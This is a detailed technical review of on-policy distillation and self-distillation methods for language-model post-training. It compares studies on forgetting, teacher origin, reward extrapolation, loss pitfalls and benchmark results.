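The RL teachers' forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-32B does better than Qwen3-8B on the harder tests, but its students still finished slightly below their starting scores, which makes the distillation ratio negative. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to the narrow training data. I would not rely heavily on the exact figure of 2.96, because they didn't repeat the training runs and the competition tests are small.

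### Why the students forgot less than their teachers

Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why OPD did less damage than RL. Suppose the teacher is the exact optimum of RL with a KL penalty, starting from a base model p₀. Then

teacher(y | s) = p₀(y | s) · exp(η·A(y)) / Z

where A is the advantage, Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. At the start of training the student is p₀, so OPD gives each token the advantage

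log teacher(y | s) − log p₀(y | s) = η·A(y) − log Z

The last term is the same for every token, so it drops out of the average update. OPD's first step therefore points in the same direction as RL's and is η times as long. The researchers estimate from the KL values in their experiments that η is between 0.20 and 0.77.

OPD's total weight change was indeed smaller, at 55% of RL's. But in the same approximation, forgetting grows with the square of the weight change, so the students should have forgotten about 31% as much as their teachers. They forgot 75% as much. This mismatch doesn't refute the derivation, which covers only the first step and concerns loss rather than accuracy. Still, if a student and teacher started from the same model, and the student trained until it matched the teacher on every input, it would have forgotten everything the teacher had, however small its first step was.

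Two changes to the training data helped. In one, with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the researchers replaced 10% of the GSM8K problems with problems from OpenR1, a broader mathematics collection. The student then beat the base model on all five tests. It matched the teacher on AIME 2024 and 2025 when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. The losses in the table use average accuracy over eight attempts, so the two sets of AIME results aren't comparable. Adding the OpenR1 problems helps because it makes the hard tests less out-of-distribution.

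The other change was to mix in coding prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher for those prompts. For the student trained on GSM8K by an RL teacher, this raised the AIME 2025 score from 60.8% to 67.5% and lowered the GSM8K score by 0.18 points. The original model scored 65.8% on AIME 2025, only four fewer correct answers out of 240, so the student probably recovered that model's ability without exceeding it.

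### Several teachers and combined skills

Developers use multi-teacher on-policy distillation to merge specialists into one model, presumably hoping that the model can combine their skills. Wang and colleagues tested whether it can, using larger external teachers for coding, tool use, mathematics and long documents. SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in existing software, requires both coding and tool use. LongBench-v2 Code consists of questions about long stretches of code.

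| Combined task | Base model | Mixed RL | Multi-teacher OPD | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6.63 | 7.79 | 8.05 | 9.84 |
| LongBench-v2 Code | 44 | 46 | 44 | 58 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the student got 44% of the teacher's gain. It scored 0.26 points higher than mixed RL, a difference of about one task out of 500, so the two methods did equally well for practical purposes.

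The second row is more striking because the student improved at both separate skills, from 92.7 to 96.3 on a coding test and from 40.5 to 53.7 on long documents, but answered questions about long code no better than before. Students that learned only one of the skills scored 42 and 40 on those questions. The long-code scores are all even numbers, which suggests a test of about 50 questions, so only the gap to the teacher (seven questions) is large enough to take seriously. Some of that gap may reflect the teacher's size, about 30 billion weights.

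In long-document mathematics, multi-teacher on-policy distillation raised the score on one test from 55.4 to 60.6 and lowered it on another from 50.9 to 49.8. It scored higher than mixed RL on both tests.

A toy experiment by the same researchers had the opposite result. A three-layer transformer learned operations of the form (a·x + b) modulo K. It practised two of them, A and B, alone, repeated, and in combination with older operations, but never with each other. The order of the two affects the result. For example, if A is 2x + 1 and B is 3x + 4, both modulo 10, then starting from 2, A followed by B gives 9, and B followed by A gives 1. On the two unseen combinations, mixed RL after a short SFT warm-up averaged 93% and 90% over five runs, while multi-teacher OPD averaged 78% and 74%.

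The OPD students did far better than their teachers, which got only 1% to 2% of the combinations right because each had learned a single operation. But RL checked answers against the correct ones on the training tasks, while OPD had only the teachers' feedback. Wang and colleagues suggest that RL may outperform OPD when the model can learn the task well from checked answers, whatever the teachers' faults. SFT on the combinations themselves reached 100%, so this task was well within the model's abilities, whereas SWE-bench Verified clearly isn't for a model of this size.

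### Problems that the teacher cannot solve

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic about OPD in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*. Most of their students were R1-Distill reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen models on solutions from its larger model R1.

The first experiment tested whether a teacher has to be able to solve the training problems. The teacher generated four solutions to each problem in a large mathematics collection. Students then trained on sets of 25,000 problems that the teacher had solved every time, had never solved, or had solved with any degree of success. The three groups finished with nearly the same accuracy.

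This fits Nie's explanation of how a student could outscore its damaged teacher, since the teacher only has to evaluate the student's tokens, not finish the problem. Training only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, still gave more than 80% of the gain from training on the full collection.

Filtering problems by how hard they were for the student made little difference either. One 1.5B student's average accuracy was 41.4% whether it trained on all the problems, only those it had failed, or only those it had solved. Dropping the problems it always solved gave 42.0%.

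Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting or Continuing?*, reached a different conclusion about problems that the student fails. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 904 problems it often got wrong, with Qwen3-4B as the main teacher, and accuracy fell in all eight configurations that they counted. If rises and falls were equally likely, all eight would move in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078. They attribute the drop to the teacher's tendency to continue the error when given a solution that has already gone wrong.

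The evidence is weaker than the probability suggests. One of the eight configurations was RL with no teacher, and another imitated reference solutions, so neither tests on-policy distillation (OPD). Most of the results come from 30 AIME problems, on which the untrained student's score ranged from 40.0% to 46.7%. Three repeats of one OPD configuration changed the score by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. Something did go wrong in these runs, but the choice of teacher may have contributed as much as the choice of problems.

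### Same-origin and cross-origin teachers

A same-origin teacher comes from the same base model as the student. In Li, Kong and colleagues' experiments, it was usually the student's starting checkpoint after further RL. A cross-origin teacher comes from a different base model, even if the same developer made both, so the researchers count Qwen3-32B as cross-origin for a Qwen3-8B student.

The main mathematics runs all used English problems, but the students were also tested on Chinese problems and on chains of problems in which the answer to one feeds into the next. Students of same-origin teachers came close to their teachers on all three kinds of test. The 7B student's cross-origin teacher, Light-R1-14B, was clearly better at mathematics than the same-origin teacher, Polaris-7B, but it produced a much weaker student, which gained almost nothing on the chained problems.

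The same pattern held when students were tested on a different subject from the one they trained on. With a same-origin teacher, students trained on mathematics prompts approached the teacher's level at programming, and those trained on programming or science prompts improved at mathematics. With a cross-origin teacher, students improved much more at programming when the prompts were about programming.

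A student that copies its teacher this broadly also copies the teacher's weaknesses. JustRL-1.5B, a mathematics specialist made by training the 1.5B student with RL, is worse at science than the original student. Training the student to copy JustRL-1.5B lowered its science score, whether the prompts were about mathematics or science.

This makes multi-teacher OPD hard to control. Li, Kong and colleagues combined JustRL with Nemotron-1.5B, another same-origin teacher that is better at science and following instructions but weaker at mathematics, and then swapped which subjects each one taught. These are the students' average scores on five mathematics tests, which started at 8.8.

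| Assignment | JustRL only | Equal shares | Nemotron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL scores mathematics prompts, Nemotron scores the rest | 19.3 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Nemotron scores mathematics prompts, JustRL scores the rest | 17.5 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

A student that saw no mathematics prompts but had JustRL as its teacher (17.5) finished ahead of one that practised mathematics with Nemotron (15.8). The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the prompts. (The 19.3 deserves some suspicion, because the paper lists exactly the same five scores for that student and for JustRL itself.)

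In another mixture, the cross-origin Light-R1-14B taught mathematics and the same-origin Polaris-7B taught science and instruction following. Giving Light-R1 a larger share of the prompts made the student worse at mathematics. The extra prompts replaced prompts for Polaris, which is also very good at mathematics.

### How both sets of results can be right

With RL teachers, the two groups' results agree more than their conclusions do. In both, the student moved towards a same-origin teacher even on tests unlike the training prompts. This helped in Li, Kong and colleagues' experiments, where the teachers were much better than their students at competition mathematics, but hurt in Wang and colleagues' experiments, where the teachers had become worse at it than the model they came from. JustRL's effect on science scores in Li, Kong and colleagues' experiments fits the same pattern.

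The two studies' results conflict when a strong teacher is used with narrow training data. In one, training on grade-school problems produced most of the usual gain, while in the other, Qwen3-32B's students fell slightly below the base model. Part of the reason may be that Qwen3-32B is cross-origin. Another part is the starting point, since a student with little left to learn can easily forget more than it gains. Qwen3-8B already scored 66% on AIME 2025, while one of Li, Kong and colleagues' 1.5B students scored only 30% after OPD.

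The limits on response length also differed. Wang and colleagues cut off training responses at 8,192 tokens for two of their three datasets and at 16,384 for the third, but allowed 32,768 in the competition tests. Li, Kong and colleagues allowed between 40,000 and 96,000 in training. RL gives no reward to a good solution that exceeds the limit, so a tight limit could train a reasoning model to end its responses too early on hard problems. If so, some of the RL teachers' forgetting is due to stopping too early, which they then passed on to their students. Neither group tested this.

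### When a better teacher teaches nothing

A teacher's origin may be a proxy for something more specific. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared JustRL-1.5B and the R1-Distill family's 7B model as teachers for the family's 1.5B model. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL-1.5B but learned nothing from the 7B model, even though the 7B model is slightly better at mathematics.

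However, the same 7B model became a good teacher for the 1.5B student after another company had trained it with RL, even though its origin was no closer to the student's than before. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the teacher needs to have something new to teach the student. Before that RL, the 7B model had learned from the same data by the same recipe as the 1.5B model, and it may have scored higher only because it fitted that data better. This could also help explain Wang and colleagues' result with Qwen3-32B and Yang, Zhang and colleagues' result with Qwen3-4B, because both used a teacher and student from the same Qwen3 series.

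When the roles were reversed, with JustRL as the student and its own pre-RL version as the teacher, OPD removed all the gains from RL. JustRL fell to about the same level with the 7B model as the teacher, even though the 7B model had scored slightly higher than JustRL. A teacher with higher benchmark scores than its student can therefore still make the student worse.

The other condition is that the two models reason in compatible ways. Li, Zuo and colleagues measure this by taking each model's 16 most likely next tokens in a state and counting the share that appears on both lists:

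overlap = (tokens on both lists) / 16, averaged over the student's states

In successful runs the overlap rose from about 72% to more than 91%, and in the failed run with the 7B teacher it hardly changed. Training only on the shared tokens worked about as well as training on all 16 of the student's tokens. But higher overlap did not always mean better performance. When the student trained on the same problems that the teacher had seen during its own RL, the overlap was lower and the student did better.

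Compatibility between teacher and student can matter even when the teacher's scores distinguish good solutions from bad ones. The failed 7B teacher's average scores separated the student's correct and incorrect responses slightly better than JustRL's did (0.75 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance). Li, Zuo and colleagues suspect that the 7B teacher's corrections at different tokens partly cancel out, but they didn't check this.

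Their main fix is to do some SFT on the teacher's solutions before OPD, which brings the student's style closer to the teacher's. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) later evaluated the released models from this recipe, with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and Qwen3-4B as the teacher. On three competition tests, the student scored 4.8 before training, 14.2 after OPD alone, 17.4 after SFT alone and 20.8 after both. The teacher scored 34.7.

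Researchers can also adapt the teacher. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation*, a project page about similar failures, reports that a 1.7B model trained with RL was a better teacher than an 8B model used as released.

### Long responses and unreliable scores

A student may reach states by itself that are unfamiliar to its teacher. *The Many Faces of On-Policy Distillation* reports that a Qwen3-14B teacher got 62.1% of graduate-level science questions right working alone, but 46.0% when it had to continue text that a student had begun.

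The problem gets worse as the student's response gets longer. Li, Zuo and colleagues took student responses of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points, and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. Training worked best when responses were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it eventually broke down, starting at the ends of the responses and spreading towards the beginning. I find this hard to reconcile with Li, Kong and colleagues' good results at limits of up to 96,000 tokens. Their students' responses may have been much shorter than the limit, or some detail of the loss may explain the difference.

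Details of the loss certainly can cause a collapse. To save memory, many implementations compute reverse KL only over the most likely tokens. Its gradient is

Σ π_S(v) · [log(π_S(v)/π_T(v)) + 1] · ∇log π_S(v)

where π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token v. Over the full vocabulary, the "+ 1" has no effect, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and so the sum of π_S·∇log π_S is zero. Over a shortened list the sum is generally not zero. The update then favors a token only if the teacher's probability for it is more than e (about 2.7) times the student's, and it pushes down tokens that the teacher likes somewhat better than the student does. In one run with the 20 likeliest tokens, training went well at first, the responses filled up with "wait" and "but" by step 700, and by step 1,000 the model wrote almost nothing except "maybe". Treating the student's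 log-probability as a fixed number inside the loss removes the extra term.

The alternative is to score only the token that the student sampled. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, consider this fragile on long responses and report a 19.8% improvement from a modified objective. But Li, Zuo and colleagues found that scoring only the sampled token works about as well as scoring 16 or 64 tokens at each position.

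### Which of the teacher's errors the student picks up

Teachers also make mistakes unrelated to the problem's difficulty. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to end a list one item too early in about 20% of their responses, an error the students initially almost never made. After 42 steps of OPD, the students' rate of this error had risen by 13 to 23 percentage points with forward KL and by less than 0.05 points with reverse KL.

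This happens because the reverse-KL update for a token shrinks as the student's own probability for that token falls, a weakness that Piskorz and colleagues also describe. When the teacher makes the error 20% of the time and the student 0.07%, the forward-KL update is nearly 50 times as large as the reverse-KL update. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation by scaling up the reverse-KL gradient at that one decision to the size of the forward-KL gradient, and the students then learned the error.

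Reverse KL often only delays when the student learns the teacher's error. With five times as many steps, three of eight runs with a Qwen3 student learned it. A Qwen3 student that already made the error in as few as 0.11% of responses learned it within the original 42 steps. Reverse KL therefore gives a student some temporary protection from errors it doesn't already make, but very little from those it shares with its teacher. A same-origin teacher probably shares more errors with the student, but the experiment doesn't compare origins. Checking only the student's single most likely response isn't enough to detect an inherited error, since this check missed it on Qwen3.

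### Going past the teacher

In ordinary OPD the student aims to match the teacher. Reward extrapolation, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, call ExOPD, sets a target further along the same path. It compares the teacher with a reference model, ideally the teacher's version before RL, and exaggerates the difference:

log target = log teacher + (λ − 1) · (log teacher − log reference) + constant

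With λ = 1, the target is the teacher. Suppose RL raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5 in a state with two possible tokens. The target probability is then about 0.59 with λ = 1.25 and about 0.67 with λ = 1.5. The idea is that RL moved the teacher in a good direction but not far enough.

Yang, Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics teacher from Qwen3-4B by RL, then distilled it back into the original model. On four competition tests, the student started at 15.4 and the teacher scored 46.0. The student reached 46.5 with OPD and 48.0 with extrapolation at λ = 1.25. The latter score was 2 points above the teacher's, and the student's gain was 107% of the teacher's. Another 100 steps of RL raised the teacher's score only to 46.9. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable.

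Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did nearly as well as on-policy distillation (OPD) when the teacher was this closely related. In a version with two teachers, one for mathematics and one for programming, SFT on the teachers' solutions scored 44.3 in mathematics, compared with 46.4 for ordinary OPD and 47.7 for extrapolation. The methods' scores differed much more with a larger teacher that scored 59.7.

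| Student | Start | SFT | OPD | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 45.3 |

Here extrapolation raised the distillation ratio from 28% to 33% for the smaller student and from 61% to 67% for the larger one. Both students remained well below the teacher.

The method's weakness is that λ multiplies every difference between the teacher and the reference, including accidental ones. *REOPD* (2026) makes this criticism and proposes a separate setting for each token. Fang and colleagues instead limit how far the target may move from the teacher in any state. With their usual limit, tokens that the teacher gives a combined probability of 0.1% can make up at most about a quarter of the target. They tested the methods on three pairs of models, again with competition mathematics.

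| Teacher and student | Start | OPD | Extrapolation | Limited extrapolation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.6 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 4.8 | 14.2 | 20.0 | 22.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.4 | 38.9 | 33.8 | 46.3 | 78.4 |

Plain extrapolation helped with two pairs and hurt with the third. The limited version did best with all three, partly because Fang and colleagues also switched from reverse to forward KL. For the first pair, their method scored 34.2 with extrapolation turned off, so about a third of its 20-point lead over OPD did not come from extrapolation. Each figure comes from one training run.

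The evidence that a student can surpass its teacher therefore comes from same-origin teachers and tests close to the training material. None of these studies tested whether extrapolation also exaggerates RL's effects on a teacher's other abilities, but the formula gives no reason to think it wouldn't. If Wang and colleagues' RL teachers had lost 11 points on hard problems, a target extrapolated beyond them could well be even worse. Li, Jiang and colleagues found that extrapolation amplified the teacher's errors that the student had already picked up.

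## Self-distillation and rewritten demonstrations

RL needs a reward, and OPD from another model needs a suitable teacher. Many developers have neither, only demonstrations written by people or by some other model. Plain SFT on these demonstrations teaches the task but can damage other abilities, partly because they are unlike what the model would write. Several methods use the model itself to reduce this mismatch. In the simplest, the model rewrites the demonstrations before training. In the most ambitious, the model reads a demonstration and then scores attempts it made without seeing it.

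### Rewriting the demonstrations

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, each instruction with a "reference answer" and asked it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. They then ran ordinary SFT on the rewrites, but for mathematics they kept the original demonstration if the rewrite reached a different final answer. The table shows the results when the demonstrations were solutions to grade-school mathematics problems.

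| Test | Before training | SFT | SFT on rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 29.4% | 31.9% | 34.4% |
| Win rate in open-ended conversation | 66.0% | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| Safe responses to jailbreak prompts | 88.9% | 54.8% | 65.6% |

Rewriting fully preserved the model's conversational ability but prevented only about a third of the loss in safety. It preserved more safety with Dolly, a dataset of general instructions, where the safe rate was 26.5% after SFT and 72.7% after SFT on rewrites. The jailbreaks were static (fixed suffixes added to harmful requests), and the scoring relied only on keywords. There was no RL baseline.

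Rewriting demonstrations does not always prevent forgetting. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, SFT still caused heavy forgetting when the starting model had written the responses itself.

### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

Another approach keeps the demonstrations unchanged and adjusts each token's weight in the loss. SFT's update for a token is the gradient of its probability p, divided by p. *InfoSFT* (2026) treats the factor 1/p as an implicit reward, which is about 1.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 100 for a token with probability 0.01. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by p, so the implicit reward is 1 for both tokens.

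But the unlikely tokens may be the ones the model needs to learn. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two Qwen models forgot slightly less with DFT than with a rival method, but only because DFT had underfitted the trained task.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, argue that a low probability is not always a sign of foreign text. If 100 words are equally good in some state, each has a probability of 0.01, and any of them is typical of the model. If the model gives 0.99 to one token and the demonstration contains another, with probability 0.01, the demonstration really does depart from the model. Their measure adds the entropy H, the model's average surprise in that state:

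φ = log p + H

first state: −4.61 + 4.61 = 0

second state: −4.61 + 0.06 = −4.55

The loss multiplies −log p by p raised to the power exp(−φ). In the first state, the exponent is 1, and the token gets the same weight as in DFT. In the second, the exponent is about 95, and the token has almost no effect on the update.

They also improved the rewriting step with hinted decoding, which blends the probabilities of two copies of the model at each token. Only the first copy is given the reference answer. The blend follows the first copy where its prediction is confident, which keeps the mathematics right, and the second copy elsewhere, which keeps the model's usual wording. After the reasoning ends, the second copy writes the final answer alone, so bad reasoning tends to produce a wrong answer that a checking program can discard.

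Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek R1. They rewrote solutions only for the problems that the model being trained had failed to solve, and used its own correct attempts for the rest. The scores are averages over three competition tests.

| Training | Base model (Qwen2.5-7B) | Instruction-tuned version | Reasoning model (R1-Distill-7B) |
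|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 33.5 | 43.6 |
| SFT on R1's solutions | 23.9 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| DFT on R1's solutions | 17.1 | 30.2 | 39.5 |
| SFT on plain rewrites | 25.0 | 35.1 | 43.7 |
| SFT on hinted rewrites | 25.5 | 36.6 | 44.6 |
| Reweighted SFT on hinted rewrites | 27.4 | 36.2 | 43.8 |

Changing the text, but not the weights, helped the two models that had already been through post-training. The benefit nearly disappeared outside mathematics. On two general reasoning tests, the instruction-tuned model averaged 61.8 before training, 59.9 after SFT on R1's solutions and 60.3 after SFT on hinted rewrites.

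Zhang and colleagues call three of their baselines "offline RL", but these train on responses sampled in advance. The paper has no ordinary RL run, so the recovered share can't be computed.

### How self-distillation fine-tuning works

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) go further and train on the student's own attempts. They call their method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a name Yang and colleagues also use for rewriting. The method is OPD with a copy of the student as the teacher. The student's prompt contains only the question, while the teacher's also contains the demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way. After each update, the teacher's weights move 1% to 5% of the way towards the student's new weights.

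The derivation uses reverse KL, but forward KL worked best in practice. The extra text doesn't have to be a demonstration. Consistency training for safety can use a prompt without its jailbreak wording, and other researchers have used a written constitution.

The method needs no reward because the demonstration supplies one indirectly. Let π* be the exact optimum of RL with a KL penalty of strength β, starting from a model π. Rearranging the earlier formula for such an optimum gives the reward:

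r(y) = β · [log π*(y) − log π(y)] + constant

π* is unknown, so Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model behaves roughly like π* when it is given a good demonstration. The reward for a response is then its log-probability with the demonstration minus its log-probability without it. Suppose the student, which doesn't see the demonstration, picks the right tool with probability 0.4, and the teacher, which does, picks it with probability 0.9. The reward for picking that tool is ln(0.9/0.4), or about +0.81. If the probability of a wrong tool falls from 0.6 to 0.1, the reward for picking it is about −1.79.

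The assumption is that the teacher is good at the task and stays close to the original model, as an RL solution would. On a tool-use dataset, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of examples unaided and 100% with the demonstration. The demonstration contains the answer, which makes the 100% less impressive, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's responses and found the reasoning valid in all of them. The teacher's KL from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the demonstrations.

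### New skills and new facts

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use or medical questions. The first number in each cell is accuracy on new examples of the trained task, and the second is the average on six older benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge and coding.

| Task | Before training | SFT | DFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 / 65.5 | 66.2 / 53.4 | 54.8 / 60.2 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
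| Tool use | 42.9 / 65.5 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 / 65.5 | 35.5 / 60.2 | 36.2 / 64.0 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT produced the best results on every task and caused little forgetting. The largest loss under SFT was in instruction following, where training on chemistry cut the score from 74.3 to 35.3. Under SDFT, the score fell only to 66.8. When one model was trained on the three tasks in sequence, it kept its earlier skills with SDFT but lost them with SFT.

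Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether SDFT scores higher only because it makes a model more consistent at finding answers it could already find. If so, its lead should shrink when every model gets many attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, and SDFT's lead over both SFT and the original model persisted up to k = 128.

They also tested whether the teacher alone explains the gains, by training students on text written by the same teacher. These students beat ordinary SFT on tool use but did worse than SDFT. This seems to conflict with Piskorz and colleagues' finding that the source of the text hardly affects accuracy under forward KL. One possible reason is that a teacher given the answer leaves out steps that the student needs.

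The test with the clearest distribution shift involved new facts. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's training data ended, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers about them. Direct questions were about facts in the articles, such as the regions that an earthquake affected. The OOD questions depended on the same facts without mentioning them directly, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025.

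| Method | Direct, all details correct | Direct, nothing incorrect | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| No training, right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

SDFT nearly matches a model that has the article in its context, and its lead over SFT is largest on the OOD questions. But SFT trained on only questions and answers, while SDFT's teacher also had the article. When the teacher had the article without the answer, the first score in the table fell from 89% to 75%. When it had only the answer, and so the same information as SFT, the score was lower still, and SDFT did worse than SFT on direct questions. Much of the 18-point OOD lead may therefore come from the article.

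Shenfeld and colleagues did not run an RL baseline because they designed their method for tasks without a reward. Their method uses about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT.

### When the model can't use the demonstration

If the demonstration doesn't change the model's predictions, the teacher and student agree on every token and the implicit reward is zero. If the model misinterprets the demonstration, the student learns the error. SDFT therefore depends on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from an example in the prompt. This ability tends to improve with model size. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT for a model with 3 billion weights, but it beat SFT by 4 points with 7 billion weights and by 7 points with 14 billion.

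*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that one correct demonstration greatly raised a teacher's accuracy, whether the same model or a larger one had written it. Adding a wrong demonstration beside the correct one lowered the accuracy, sometimes below its level with no demonstration.

The method also works poorly for changing a model's overall style of writing. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. Some students also began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

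### A comparison with RL on mathematics

In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method for mathematics called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). The teacher has fixed weights and receives a reference solution. They trained three Qwen3 models and ran both SFT and GRPO on the same dataset, so the recovered share can be calculated. The scores are averages over three mathematics competitions.

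| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO, peak | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, peak | Recovered share, step 100 / peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 86% / 119% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 68% / 122% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 | 353% / 400% |

These shares make OPSD look more effective than it was. SFT lowered all three scores, and those losses make up 48% to 68% of the gap between SFT and GRPO, so leaving the starting model unchanged would count as recovering that much of the gap. At step 100, the 4B model had a share of 68% but had gained only 0.2 points over its starting score.

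The peaks also overstate performance, because they were picked using the test scores themselves. For OPSD, they seem to combine different checkpoints, since the smallest model's best result on one competition came at step 50 and its results on the other two match those at step 100. The shares for that model mean little, because GRPO hardly improved it. The rewards did not vary in more than half of its batches, so those batches gave GRPO nothing to learn from.

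OPSD needed much less generated text than GRPO, with one response of at most 1,024 tokens per problem compared with eight of up to 16,000. But it's doubtful that the reference solutions were responsible for its gains. In Zhao and colleagues' best setup, the student wrote its responses with Qwen3's thinking mode off, and the teacher judged them with it on. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the reference solution from the teacher's prompt and found that the teacher's probabilities hardly changed. They conclude that OPSD mainly passes on the habits of the thinking mode.

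### Problems outside the training set

Self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO) is a variant for tasks where a program can check the answers. The teacher receives a correct attempt by the same model at the same problem, along with feedback such as error messages. Its developers reported that SDPO scored higher than GRPO on coding, science and tool use.

The original coding test of SDPO used the same problems for training and testing, holding back only some of the test cases. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. On the unseen half, GRPO raised the scores of three models by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points. The models trained with SDPO had learned the training problems well, and their programs usually passed the held-back test cases too, so the original test could not have revealed their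 failure on new problems.

In the science experiment, Qwen3-8B was trained on one subject and tested on three others and on tool use. The table gives the change in points from the starting model.

| Trained on | SDPO, same subject | SDPO, other domains | GRPO, same subject | GRPO, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +22.0 | −12.8 | +20.5 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | +36.4 | −16.6 | +27.6 | +1.6 |
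| Materials science | +14.5 | −7.1 | +17.2 | +1.2 |
| Physics | +13.9 | −12.5 | +13.2 | +0.9 |

Some of this may come from the model losing the answer format. After SDPO on physics, accuracy on tool use averaged 12.5% with a standard deviation of 16.6 points across four runs, which would be consistent with a few runs where the model almost stopped producing valid calls. Training with SDPO on tool use did not harm performance on other tasks (+0.9), but accuracy on tool use itself fell by 4.4 points.

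*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a less uniform pattern. Training on mathematics with SDPO raised a competition score from 32.7 to 56.4, compared with 44.7 for GRPO, but lowered a logic score from 81.6 to 74.5, while GRPO lowered it by less than a point. Scores mostly improved on tests very close to the training domain or very far from it, and the largest losses were on tests in between.

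After training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in sequence, SDPO's accuracy on tool use was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training, while GRPO finished above the starting model in every category. When its teacher was updated quickly to follow the student, SDPO's accuracy collapsed to near zero after the third domain. SDFT had not collapsed over a sequence of three tasks, perhaps because its teacher was given stable outside demonstrations, whereas SDPO's teacher is given the model's own attempts, which drift as the model changes.

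Adhinarta and colleagues also tested the theory behind these methods. If a model that has read a solution were the optimum of RL, self-distillation would update the weights in the same direction as RL. On Qwen3 models, GRPO's updates matched the direction that raises reward on held-out problems better than the updates from OPSD and SDPO, which often pointed away from it. The researchers didn't test SDFT this way. None of these comparisons between SDPO and GRPO gives a recovered share, because none includes a matching run of plain SFT.

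### How the teacher's knowledge removes doubt

A model working on a hard problem often writes "Wait" or "Hmm" and goes back to check a step. A teacher that can see the solution doesn't need to check. If the student writes "Wait" with probability 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the token gets an advantage of ln(0.02/0.2), or −2.3, even if the check would have caught an error. Training then makes the student write as confidently as a model that can see the solution, even though the student won't have the solution at test time.

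In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used 100 mathematics problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B usually failed and counted ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe".

| What the model sees | Accuracy | Tokens | Words of doubt | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
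| Also a solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Also a solution with its full reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The responses became shorter, and expressions of doubt became less frequent. Kim and colleagues then ran SFT separately on 800 correct responses of each kind. The model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8 to 51.0 after training on responses it had written unaided, and to 20.2 after training on responses it had written with access to the full solution.

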